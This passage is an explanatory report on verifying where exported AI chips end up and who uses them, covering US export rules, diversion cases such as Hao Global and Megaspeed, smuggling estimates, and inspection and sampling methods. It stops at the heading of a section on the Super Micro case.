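# Tracking AI Chips After Sale: What Location Checks Establish, and What They Leave Unknown About Who Runs the Workloads

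## What export controls cover and what has to be verified

Tracking an AI chip after sale means finding out where it is, who holds it and who is using it. The need arises mainly from US export controls. Since October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which it writes and enforces. BIS decides whether to grant a license before a chip ships, based largely on what the seller and buyer declare. The chip may be resold, moved across a border or rented out months later, and BIS then needs another source of information.

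*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Other chips stay at the location their export license approved, but a company that could not have bought them rents them over the internet. Methods for tracking chips range from shipping records and inspections to timing a chip's signed reply to a distant server, and most of them show where a chip is. The EAR also restrict chips according to whom they are for, and a chip's location is weak evidence of that.

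### Chips, servers and clusters

An AI chip is a high-performance data-center processor, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU). Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images, which, like running a neural network, requires many simple calculations at the same time. The basic step is the multiply-accumulate, which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. The chip designer Qualcomm (2024) places this operation at the core of AI workloads. A neural network stores what it has learned as large grids of numbers, called weights, and processes data by multiplying it by one grid after another.

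Developers need this arithmetic both to train models and to run them. To train a model, they run huge amounts of data through it and adjust its weights a little each time, which occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months for the largest models. To run a finished model, they compute an answer to each query without changing the weights. One answer takes very little computation compared with a training run, but the total grows with the number of users. The same chips can do both jobs, so a buyer who states one purpose can still use them for the other.

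Developers train large models on many chips at once. Server makers commonly mount eight GPUs in a server, along with ordinary processors, memory and network equipment, and Nvidia also sells a cabinet-sized rack, the GB200 NVL72, that holds 72 GPUs. Data-center operators connect servers into clusters over fast internal networks, so a single job can spread across all of them. The person who starts the job can be anywhere. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that remote access generally means using the computing power of chips in another company's data center without receiving the hardware, software or technology.

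### Total processing performance

US rules need a number for how powerful a chip is, and the main one is total processing performance (TPP). The National Law Review (2026) gives the formula in words: twice the peak rate of multiply-accumulates, times the bit length of the numbers involved. With the rate in trillions per second, this is

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times (\text{multiply-accumulates per second, in trillions}) \times (\text{bit length})$$

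The factor of two appears because engineers count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. For example, a small machine-vision accelerator described in a note by the chipmaker Texas Instruments, TI (2023), performs 1,024 multiply-accumulates on 8-bit numbers in each clock cycle. At its top speed of a billion cycles per second, that is about 2 trillion operations per second. Multiplying the 2 by the 8-bit length gives a TPP of roughly 16.

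For Nvidia's H100, the National Law Review lists a TPP of 15,832, nearly a thousand times as much. Dividing that figure by 8 bits leaves 1,979 trillion operations per second, or 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulates:

$$2 \times 989.5 \times 8 = 15{,}832$$

The formula includes bit length because chips process shorter, less precise numbers faster. A chip that handles 16-bit numbers at half its 8-bit speed has the same TPP at either length (2 × 494.75 × 16 is again 15,832), so its designer can't lower the TPP by advertising only the slower rate.

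Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips in a group. The figures below are the National Law Review's approximations, except the one for the eight-GPU server, which is the H100 figure multiplied by eight.

| Hardware | Approximate TPP |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 |
| Server with eight H100s | 126,656 |
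| GB200 NVL72 rack (72 B200s) | 2,592,000 |

TPP is a ceiling calculated from the manufacturer's performance claims, so an unused H100 has the same TPP as one that is training a model. TPP also leaves out memory, which is why the H100 and the H200 share a row in the table although the H200 has more and faster memory. Where memory matters, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adds a separate test. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X falls just under the TPP limit, and Nvidia's B200 is well over it.

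### What the rules restrict

Whether an export needs a license depends on the item, the destination and the company it is for.

The EAR sort items by Export Control Classification Number. 3A090 covers the advanced chips, and 4A090 covers computers and assemblies that contain them. Some servers fall under a different number because of another feature, such as encryption. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) added paragraphs ending in ".z" to nine other classifications so that the chip controls still apply to these servers when they contain controlled chips. That rule also changed the test for a controlled chip. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), BIS stopped using the speed of a chip's connections to other chips as a criterion and added a threshold for performance density, meaning computing power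 relative to the chip's area. The change was aimed at buyers who might combine many smaller chips to match the performance of the restricted ones.

Most of these chips never pass through the United States, because US companies design them and factories abroad make them. The EAR still cover them through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US jurisdiction to certain foreign-made goods that depend on US technology. A controlled chip made abroad stays controlled after a foreign company builds it into a board or a server (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The rules apply to exports, to reexports from one foreign country to another, and to transfers within a foreign country.

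The EAR sort destinations into country groups. The October 2023 rules required a license for shipments to more than forty countries. Applications for Macau and Country Group D:5 (the countries under a US arms embargo, including China) faced a presumption of denial, while BIS leaned towards approving most applications for the rest. Malaysia and Singapore were not on the list, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that shipments to either country have needed a license since 19 November 2026 unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States.

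Under the last test, in force since 2023, a license requirement applies to a chip delivered anywhere in the world if it is "for an entity" that is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent (the company at the top of the ownership chain) is headquartered there. Without this test, a Chinese company could have avoided the requirement by ordering through a foreign subsidiary. BIS also keeps an Entity List of named organizations that face special license requirements. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) postpones until 10 January 2027 a rule that would extend those requirements to affiliates of listed companies.

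An official who knows only where a chip is going may not be able to tell which export policy applies, because the policy can also depend on where the buyer's parent company is headquartered. Under the January 2026 revision, an H200 that goes from the United States to a buyer in China can qualify for case-by-case review, but the same chip going to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia faces a presumption of denial.

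BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, because the provider ships nothing to the user. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes how companies that could not buy the chips were able to rent capacity in data centers outside the restricted countries, and how BIS moved to limit this only with the rule of November 2026.

### The parties between designer and user

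A chip can be sold several times before anyone switches it on. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the sales channels for Nvidia's chips. Some customers buy from Nvidia, which designs the chips, while others buy from server makers such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo, or through distributors and resellers. The few large distributors seldom sell directly to the final customer. They supply resellers, most of which are small firms around the world. Jacob Feldgoise, who studies chip tracking at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Tavenner that each of these transactions is an opportunity for smuggling.

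According to Avellar and Grunewald, Nvidia and the server makers are not legally responsible for what happens to a chip after a distributor or reseller sells it, unless they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert it. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability of diversion. Sellers must ask about any warning signs they notice and may not deliberately keep themselves ignorant. Foreign resellers are also liable under the EAR, but proving a case against one can require company records and inspections in a country whose government may not help.

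After the final sale, the owner of the chips may or may not be the operator, the company that runs them in the data center. The operator rents them to a tenant, which may be working for customers of its own whom the operator does not know. BIS allowed for this division in a since-rescinded authorization program for data centers. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) notes that under the program, different companies could own the building, guard it, own the computing equipment, handle its digital security and have access to the computing power.

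### Five questions about one server

Consider a server with eight H100s in a Malaysian data center. A Singapore company owns and operates it, and rents it to a subsidiary of a Chinese firm, whose engineers log in over the internet. Assume that the seller broke no rule in shipping it and that the shipping papers are accurate. There are five things an investigator might want to know:

1. Which chip is this? One of eight particular H100s, each with its own serial number and built-in cryptographic key.
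2. Where is it? In Malaysia.
3. Who holds it? The Singapore company.
4. Who directs its workload? The Chinese firm's subsidiary, possibly on behalf of someone else.
5. What does it compute? Nothing so far settles this. It might be training a language model, answering queries or ranking products for an online shop.

Avellar and Grunewald sort verification methods into three groups, for location, end user and end use. Their end-user group covers both companies that acquire chips and companies that get access to computing power. For this server, the two need to be checked separately, because the buyer is in Singapore while the tenant using it belongs to a group headquartered in China. An invoice can identify the buyer, but the tenant's name is in the operator's customer records, and the tenant's parent has to be traced through company registries.

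A true answer to any of the questions can leave the next one open. Suppose an H100 signs a message with its built-in key, which is called attestation. The signature proves which chip is answering, and it would look the same if the chip were in Shenzhen. (The proof of identity is still necessary. Without it, a location check might find some other computer that replies on the chip's behalf.)

Suppose a reliable check puts the chip in Malaysia, and the Singapore company then sells the server to another firm in the same building. The next location check gives the same result because the chip has not moved. Yet the sale is an in-country transfer under the EAR and may need its own license. If the new owner's ultimate parent is in China, BIS would presumably deny the license.

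If the Singapore company keeps the server and rents out access to it, an inspector can still visit, check the serial numbers and ownership papers, and find everything in order. A rental can also begin or end in an afternoon, while moving a rack of servers takes planning and transport, so information about who is using a server goes out of date much faster than information about where it is. BIS's January 2026 revision already treats the holder and the remote user separately. Applicants who want case-by-case review must list remote users from China and several other countries, and certify that the recipient will screen its customers to keep out unauthorized ones.

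Knowing the tenant's name and full ownership would not show what the server is computing, which can matter legally. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the November 2026 rule exempts computing used exclusively for commercial recommender systems, the software that suggests products or content to users, provided that someone files a report with BIS. Conversely, an operator who could see that the job was a training run would still not know who would receive the finished model.

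If a location check finds this server in Shenzhen, BIS has a strong lead without knowing anything about the tenant or the workload, because nobody authorized the move. BIS does need to compare the result against the license record, since some H100-class chips may now be in China lawfully. If the check finds the server in Malaysia, it rules out one kind of violation but gives no evidence about who is renting the server, because the result would be the same if the tenant were a Malaysian bank.

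## How AI chips are diverted, and how many

Diversion usually begins when a company that the seller has no obvious reason to refuse buys the chips. The company gives a false account of who will use them and sends them through one or more other countries to a buyer in China. Court records describe several such deliveries in detail. The total number of diverted chips is much harder to establish, and the plausible range for 2024 and 2025 is from about 200,000 to more than a million.

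### From purchase to delivery

The case of Hao Global, a small Texas company, shows most of the steps in a diversion, and the main facts are not in dispute because the company and its owner pleaded guilty. The Wire China reports that Hao Global bought 60 H100 baseboards from Lenovo in October 2024 for $10.8 million. Each baseboard, a circuit board, connects up to eight GPUs, so the order covered up to 480 chips at about $22,500 each. The owner told Lenovo's compliance team that the chips were for a user in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. Under the owner's account, the sale was domestic and Lenovo needed no export license. In November a logistics company collected the boards from Lenovo's distribution center in North Carolina, took them to New York, and flew them to Singapore and then Hong Kong.

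Hao Global was one target of Operation Gatekeeper, a Justice Department investigation described in Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown Of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025). The guilty pleas cover H100s and H200s worth at least $160 million. Prosecutors also charged two other businessmen, who allegedly conspired with employees of a Hong Kong logistics company and a Chinese AI company. According to the charging documents, the network relabeled Nvidia's chips with a nonexistent brand and declared them as generic computer parts. One of the two men allegedly helped organize sham inspections to mislead US officials about where the chips were going. Relabeling can fool a customs officer who reads the box and the paperwork, but it does not change the cryptographic key inside the chip.

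Other diverters declare a real foreign destination and ship the goods onward from there, which is called transshipment. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) accuses Greg Lui, the owner of a California technology company, of smuggling servers to China this way. Federal authorities arrested him on 1 October 2026. According to the indictment, as described in Kovar's *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (2026), Lui and others allegedly bought servers through his company, EarthMade Computer, in 2023 and 2024, submitted documents that named permissible users and destinations, and routed the servers through Malaysia and Singapore. In one alleged transaction, he ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million and had them sent from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. An alleged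 co-conspirator later told a Malaysian official that those servers had gone to a buyer in China. At that price, about $281,000 a server, $300 million would buy just over a thousand servers.

According to the indictment, two Malaysian shipping companies also paid EarthMade more than $176 million between January and October 2024. It is odd for a shipping company to pay for servers that someone else is supposed to be buying and using, and a seller or bank that saw both the invoice and the transfer might have asked about it.

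Malaysia and Singapore were useful for diversion because shipments there did not need a license at the time, according to Khaleej Times' *US arrests man over alleged smuggling of $300 million worth of computer* (2026). From late 2023, those shipments did need a license if the buyer was headquartered in China, so a diverter had to lie about the user as well as the destination.

Singapore has also charged companies further along the chain of sales. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* describes a case in which two companies bought 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025. Prosecutors allege that the buyers had reason to believe the servers were linked to criminal activity by Aperia. The case now involves five people and six companies.

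A seller can also follow the rules and still lose track of the hardware. On 30 November 2026, the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte confirmed the origin of a rack found in a Shanghai data center with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200 and B300. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that Gigabyte traced the serial numbers to a sample unit it had shipped to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. The company said it had obtained every required export permit and signed agreements barring resale to restricted destinations. It has asked the customer, which it did not name, for an explanation. Gigabyte could use the serial numbers to identify the first buyer once someone had found the rack, about a year after the sale, but not to detect when the rack left Malaysia.

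It is unclear whether the onward shipment broke Malaysian law. The Rakyat Post reports that the government admits it lacks specific laws to stop physical re-exports of chips, but Tom's Hardware reports that Malaysia has required permits to export or transship advanced US accelerators since July 2025.

### What procurement and trade records show

C4ADS, a US nonprofit research group, works from documents that outsiders can obtain, whereas prosecutors can seize emails and bank records. In September 2026, it described three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach users in China. The values in the table come from C4ADS (2026) and measure different things.

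| Route | Period | Recorded | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases by universities and research institutes | July 2025 to January 2026 | 56 chips, $1.7 million | Chips named in Chinese procurement contracts |
| Transshipment through Vietnam, India and Malaysia | 2023 to 2025 | 50 shipments, $13.4 million | Shipments to Hong Kong and China in trade data |
| Opaque corporate ownership | 2022 to 2025 | $4.6 billion | All Nvidia hardware that one company, Megaspeed, imported |

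The university purchases are easy to miss because the chips are a few lines in large contracts that cover many products and vendors. Regional resellers unlicensed to sell Nvidia products often handle the sales. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) describes a state-owned telecommunications institute that bought four A100s, the generation before the H100, from a supplier that was not an authorized Nvidia distributor. The project was listed in the contract as a "refined communications management platform". The report also describes a Shanghai Maritime University tender for two A800s and ten gaming cards to control a container terminal remotely.

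These contracts are good evidence that Chinese institutions can buy restricted chips, but weaker evidence of recent smuggling. Nvidia could sell the A100 in China until October 2022, and the A800, which it designed for Chinese customers, until the United States restricted that chip too in late 2023. A reseller who delivers either model in 2025 may have smuggled it or be selling old stock.

*China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025), by the research group All Eyes on Wagner, uses trade records to trace A100s from Nvidia's Singapore branch through Taiwan to Vietnam. A Vietnamese company with apparent links to a Chinese one then sent batches of 8 and 16 to ELB International in Hong Kong. ELB also appears in the C4ADS data. According to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, ELB and another company,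 Profit New, dominate the Hong Kong end of the trade, and Profit New accounted for $8.7 million on one day in March 2025. That is about two-thirds of the total value C4ADS found on this route over three years. Vietnam has chip-testing facilities, which give a shipment from Taiwan a plausible reason to go there. Some of the high-value entries lacked weights, freight charges or insurance costs, and some had suspiciously round declared values.

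The two routes together account for about $15 million, a twentieth of what prosecutors allege in the Lui case alone. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the volume, because it counted only chips named in documents. If a smuggler declared H100s as generic computer parts, as the Gatekeeper network allegedly did, the count would not include them.

Tom's Hardware presents the $4.6 billion as the value of chips that went to China, but C4ADS gives it as Megaspeed's total imports. Several investigations are under way into where those chips are now.

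### Megaspeed: chips moved or chips rented

Megaspeed International is a Singapore cloud company that, according to press accounts, became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia within about two years. It grew out of the overseas business of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company, and the Singapore firm Swiftdata bought it in 2023. Swiftdata's ultimate ownership is still unclear. C4ADS says only that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China.

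US officials have voiced two suspicions about Megaspeed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant*. The company allegedly sent restricted hardware to facilities in Malaysia and Indonesia run by its subsidiary Speedmatrix. From there, the hardware could have been shipped to China, or it could have stayed in the data centers and served Chinese users remotely.

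The suspicion of physical transfer rests largely on a Bloomberg count quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 GPUs from 2023 to November 2025, but Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Smuggling could explain the difference of about 50,000, but so could chips in transit, in storage or at a site Nvidia had not catalogued. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* reports that Nvidia had said by then that it had found no evidence of diversion.

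Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) reconstructs the inquiry from a joint statement that the Commerce and Justice departments issued on 16 November 2026. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean officers visited Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, and Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation, but the departments announced no charges in the statement.

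A week after the statement, BIS added Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and five other companies to the Entity List. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports that BIS cited a "significant risk" that they could divert advanced computing products to unauthorized users. This is a judgment about what might happen, which requires less proof than a criminal charge. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has hired a US law firm to count all its GPUs. Malaysia's trade ministry is investigating whether Speedmatrix re-exported any GPUs, and Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim has said there is no evidence that Megaspeed hardware left the country. The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation* notes that Singapore's authorities are investigating only whether Megaspeed broke Singapore's own laws.

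The Gigabyte rack may link Megaspeed to hardware in China, because financing documents connect it to a Shanghai facility associated with a former Megaspeed executive. This does not show that Megaspeed sent the rack, since Gigabyte has not named its Malaysian customer and Megaspeed says the executive left in August 2025.

The evidence of rental is more detailed. The Business Times' *Megaspeed records reveal US$13 billion in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit* carries Reuters' findings from records of 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025. The records list $13.3 billion in contracts for restricted Nvidia hardware. Some of the largest involve Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which BIS put on the Entity List along with Megaspeed. One entry lists a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems, and another lists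 a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Blackwell chips. Both amended an agreement under which Megaspeed would supply computing power from data centers abroad. The records do not show any hardware reaching China, who the end users were, or whether Chinese firms logged in remotely.

Megaspeed broke US export law if it shipped 50,000 restricted chips from Malaysia to China without a license, but the law at the time was far more permissive if it kept them in Malaysia and rented them to Alibaba. In May, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) described such rentals as neither clandestine nor illicit. One of its examples is a $1.2 billion deal that gave the Chinese company Tencent access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese cloud provider.

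Renting still carried legal risk, though, because of the 2023 rule on chips that are "for an entity" headquartered in China. The two Apex entries each come to about $3.45 million per system, a price for a whole rack of chips rather than a single server. When a customer commits billions of dollars to specific machines, an investigator could ask whether the operator bought them on the customer's behalf. If so, the original shipment may have needed a license even though the later rental did not. The answer would depend on contract terms, dates and what the supplier knew.

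Megaspeed's inventory could largely settle whether chips were physically transferred. If the law firm finds every GPU in an approved data center, that would remove the suspicion about the 50,000 chips, but it would not show who had been using them.

### Estimates of the total

Feldgoise told Tavenner that indictments and journalism have exposed more than ten schemes, which together set a minimum for the number of chips diverted. An analyst estimating the total has to guess what share remains hidden. For example, 100,000 chips known to have reached China would imply a total of 200,000 if they were half of the flow, or a million if they were a tenth.

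Even a minimum estimate of how many chips have been diverted depends on which cases an analyst accepts. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power, added up public allegations and got a total of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents diverted by the end of 2025. (This unit weights each chip by its speed at 8-bit arithmetic, so in Epoch's table an A100 counts as about a third of an H100 and a B200 as about two and a half.) Epoch says the total is neither a minimum nor a maximum, because courts have not tested most of the allegations and some of the chips may never have arrived. Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the total: the Super Micro case, in which prosecutors allege that $2.5 billion worth of servers were diverted, and the 50,000 chips apparently missing from Megaspeed's sites. If the Megaspeed chips turned out to be in a Malaysian warehouse, the total would fall by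 more than a third.

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), an earlier paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), used black-market sales inside China to estimate that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a 90 percent interval from 20,000 to 800,000. The estimate multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each one sells. Selling these chips is legal in China, so vendors advertise, and the inputs came from reporters who had contacted sellers. Some sellers offered a few dozen chips a month, while others described orders of hundreds or thousands.

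Epoch reuses the ranges from that paper, which makes it possible to see where the uncertainty comes from. The number of vendors in 2024 lies between 38 and 150, and the yearly sales of a vendor between 204 and 12,000 chips. The geometric midpoints of the two ranges are about 75 vendors and 1,565 chips:

$$75 \times 1{,}565 \approx 117{,}000$$

That is close to the published estimate. Multiplying the low ends of the ranges gives fewer than 8,000 chips, and the high ends give 1.8 million. Both extremes are improbable, but they show how much the estimate depends on sales per vendor, which nobody has measured.

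Epoch's own model estimates the number of diverted chips from both the export side and the market side. On the export side, Epoch discounts the allegations for error and for chips that never arrived, then divides by the share of diversion that anyone detects. It assumes that share is about 25 percent, with a range of 10 to 80, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. This gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents. On the market side, Epoch follows the CNAS method, but allows for some vendors who sold far more during the 2025 ban on Nvidia's H20 (a weaker chip made for China) and adds an allowance for chips that bypass the vendors. This gives 700,000. Epoch averages the simulated results from the two sides to get its headline estimate of 660,000, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

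Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended the CNAS figure through 2025. The table gives medians or central estimates, with 90 percent intervals in parentheses, mostly as Epoch reports them.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 (20,000–800,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Zakaria | 2024–2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
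| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |

Tavenner cites a figure of more than 450,000 chips, which is close to Epoch's chip count. It is much lower than 660,000 only because it counts chips rather than H100-equivalents. The three estimates are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch used the CNAS method for half of its model, so a mistake about the Chinese market would affect all three. The main independent check is the export side of Epoch's model, which depends on a detection rate that is close to a guess.

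All three count only hardware that physically entered China. They exclude Tencent's 15,000 rented B200s and anything Alibaba may have rented from Megaspeed.

### Nvidia's reply and Lava's scan

Nvidia considers the problem negligible. In October 2026 a spokesperson said that the diversion found in recent court cases amounted to "less than one half of one percent", and called smuggling "a nonfactor" next to the computing power China already has at home. Even if the percentage is right, it covers only the cases prosecutors have brought and leaves out any diversion they missed. Epoch's median would be about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power and roughly a third of China's, which is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's description. At the bottom of Epoch's range, smuggling is a secondary but still meaningful source for China. After the Lui arrest, Nvidia made a different argument, telling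 Bloomberg that smuggling was "a losing proposition, legally, economically, and technically", as Cybernews' *US arrests tech executive over alleged $300M GPU diversion to China* reports. Nvidia has also said that it is cooperating with congressional investigations and has answered Washington's request for documents about Megaspeed.

The October statement responded to the security firm Lava, which had looked for restricted chips remotely over the internet. Many data-center operators run DCGM Exporter, an Nvidia tool that reports the condition of their GPUs. Some leave it open without a password, so anyone who connects can see each GPU's model name and unique identifier. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), Lava found more than 12,000 GPUs worldwide this way, including 4,724 at internet addresses that geolocation data placed in China.

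Many of these chips would be unremarkable in China, such as 160 gaming cards that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. But 374 were Blackwell chips, mostly in groups of eight, as in a data-center server. The 374 included 32 B300s, which are newer than the export controls and so can't be stock from before them. Lava nevertheless said its finding "does not establish that any export-control violation occurred."

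One reason is that an internet address identifies a connection to a network, and geolocation services infer a place from records about that network. A server in Malaysia can send its traffic through a proxy or virtual private network (VPN) in China, and observers will see a Chinese address. A smuggler would want the opposite, a server in Shenzhen with an address in Singapore. Lava's count could therefore include chips outside China and miss chips inside it. It also misses every operator who closed the monitoring tool to outsiders, as a careful smuggler presumably would.

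## Records, inspections and return requests

Unlike Lava's scan, older ways of checking on goods abroad work even if the chip is switched off. An investigator can read the shipping papers, visit the data center or ask the owner to send the chip in. These methods depend on genuine papers and labels, and on staff telling the truth. In the Super Micro case of 2026, prosecutors say a group forged records, moved serial-number stickers onto replica servers and lied to a US inspector.

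Avellar and Grunewald rate each method's effectiveness as low, medium or high. These ratings are qualitative judgments, not measured detection rates. "Novel" in the table means that nobody yet uses the method to verify export controls, so its effectiveness rating is a forecast.

| Method | What the checker examines | Effectiveness | Maturity | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export document checks | Papers for a sample of chips | Low | Relatively established | Not invasive |
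| On-site inspection | Hardware and serial numbers, in person | High | Established | Invasive |
| Remote video inspection | Live feed from fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively established | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
| Auditor-directed walkthrough | Live video from staff who follow instructions | Medium | Relatively established | Relatively invasive |
| Random return request | The chip itself | High | Novel | Relatively invasive |

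BIS or an accredited private auditor could carry out any of the five. An exporter's own compliance staff could also do the document checks.

### Export documents

An auditor traces documents by picking a random sample of chips and following each one through the papers from manufacturer to data center. The auditor first checks that the parties, quantities and destinations match across the export license, the purchase order, the invoice, the buyer's statement of who will use the chips, and the electronic declaration that exporters file with the US government before shipping. The auditor then compares these papers with the carrier's tracking data, the air waybill or bill of lading that traveled with the goods, and the receiving warehouse's log. Avellar and Grunewald think language models could do much of this work if BIS built a platform where companies uploaded their papers. BIS already has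 the authority to review such records, but it is unclear how systematically it does so.

If all the records match, the auditor knows that the parties gave a consistent account of the shipment. A mismatch, such as a warehouse that logged 40 servers from an invoice for 60, is a good reason to investigate. But matching records can all contain the same false information, and they give little evidence of where a chip went after it arrived.

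The Hao Global case, in which a Texas company bought chips for a buyer in Shenzhen, shows that a signed statement can fail to keep chips in the country. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* reports that the owner, Alan Hsu, had acknowledged in writing that the goods must stay in the United States unless he had a license. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reports that his shipping papers described the cargo as items such as "adapter modules, adapter cards and computer servers". Checking the company would have revealed more than checking its papers, because it had been inactive until October 2024 and operated from a vacant office suite with a fake address. Commerce Department agents stopped a shipment of 32 chips in Atlanta in February 2025, but prosecutors estimate that about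 $50 million worth of chips reached China.

Forgers may also work for the companies whose documents an auditor would normally trust. Taiwan indicted nine people in August 2026 for allegedly helping to forge documents that covered up illegal server exports to China. They include an Nvidia senior manager and two Super Micro employees, according to an Ars Technica story excerpted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026).

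Following every chip through every reseller would take too much work in too many countries. Avellar and Grunewald therefore limit document checks to confirming that US companies and their foreign subsidiaries aren't selling directly to prohibited customers. They expect the method to work only against diverters of low to moderate sophistication.

### A registry of serial numbers and owners

An inspector can only notice that a chip is missing if they know it should be there. BIS has quantities and end users from license applications and export filings, but these record shipments over time and don't show what a site holds today. Its general recordkeeping rules do not require inventory logs, but Data Center Validated End Users, operators that BIS has approved in advance, must keep them and report twice a year.

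Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS create a central registry with the serial number and owner of each controlled chip. Exporters would report their sales, and ideally foreign resellers would too. BIS could then look for contradictions, such as two companies claiming the same chip. Gigabyte could trace the serial numbers of the Blackwell rack in Shanghai only as far as its Malaysian customer. A registry that covered resales might have led to a later owner.

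The registry would be least reliable for the chips that matter most, because a smuggler would not report the sale to China and the entry would still list the last lawful owner. Coverage of resales would also depend on foreign companies and governments, some of which might refuse to take part. A registry entry therefore establishes who is responsible for a chip, but someone still has to check whether that owner has it.

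### On-site inspection and sampling

Before an on-site inspection, the company sends its license, an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, its arrival logs, and the names and credentials of the staff who will guide the visit. Inspectors check the serial numbers on a random sample of chips against the inventory and BIS's records. They also take photographs stamped with the time and place, and write a report on any discrepancy. If the labels are genuine, this proves that the sampled chips were in the building that day.

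A modest sample is enough to detect a large gap. If a fraction $p$ of a site's chips is missing and the inspector looks for $n$ chips chosen at random, the probability of finding at least one gap is about

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With 5 percent of the chips missing and a sample of 60, this gives

$$1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 0.95$$

The result barely depends on the size of the site. Sixty checks work about as well for 100,000 chips as for 2,000, so sampling takes little work even at large data centers. But the probability of finding a gap falls quickly as the missing share shrinks. Suppose 1 percent of the chips are missing, which is 1,000 chips at a site with 100,000. An inspector who checks 60 chips will then find a gap only 45 percent of the time, and needs about 300 checks to get back to 95 percent.

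The 95 percent figure holds only if the sample is random, and the inspector needs a complete list of chips to draw a random sample. If the operator writes the list and leaves out the chips it sold, the inspector will find every chip on it. Checking 60 chips in a single rack is also unreliable, because diverters tend to move whole servers or racks. If 5 percent of the racks are gone, a rack picked at random has only a 5 percent chance of being one of them.

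The inspector also has to be able to tell whether the chips are genuine. If the operator has replaced each missing chip with a replica and the inspector recognizes a replica half the time, the chance of finding a problem drops from 95 to 78 percent. If the inspector cannot recognize replicas at all, the chance is zero, however large the sample.

A gap can also have an innocent explanation. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent a year because of failures. At that rate, if an inventory were one year out of date, a sample of 60 chips would include at least one replacement about 24 percent of the time. The inspector should ask for repair records before concluding that anyone diverted a chip.

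### The Super Micro case

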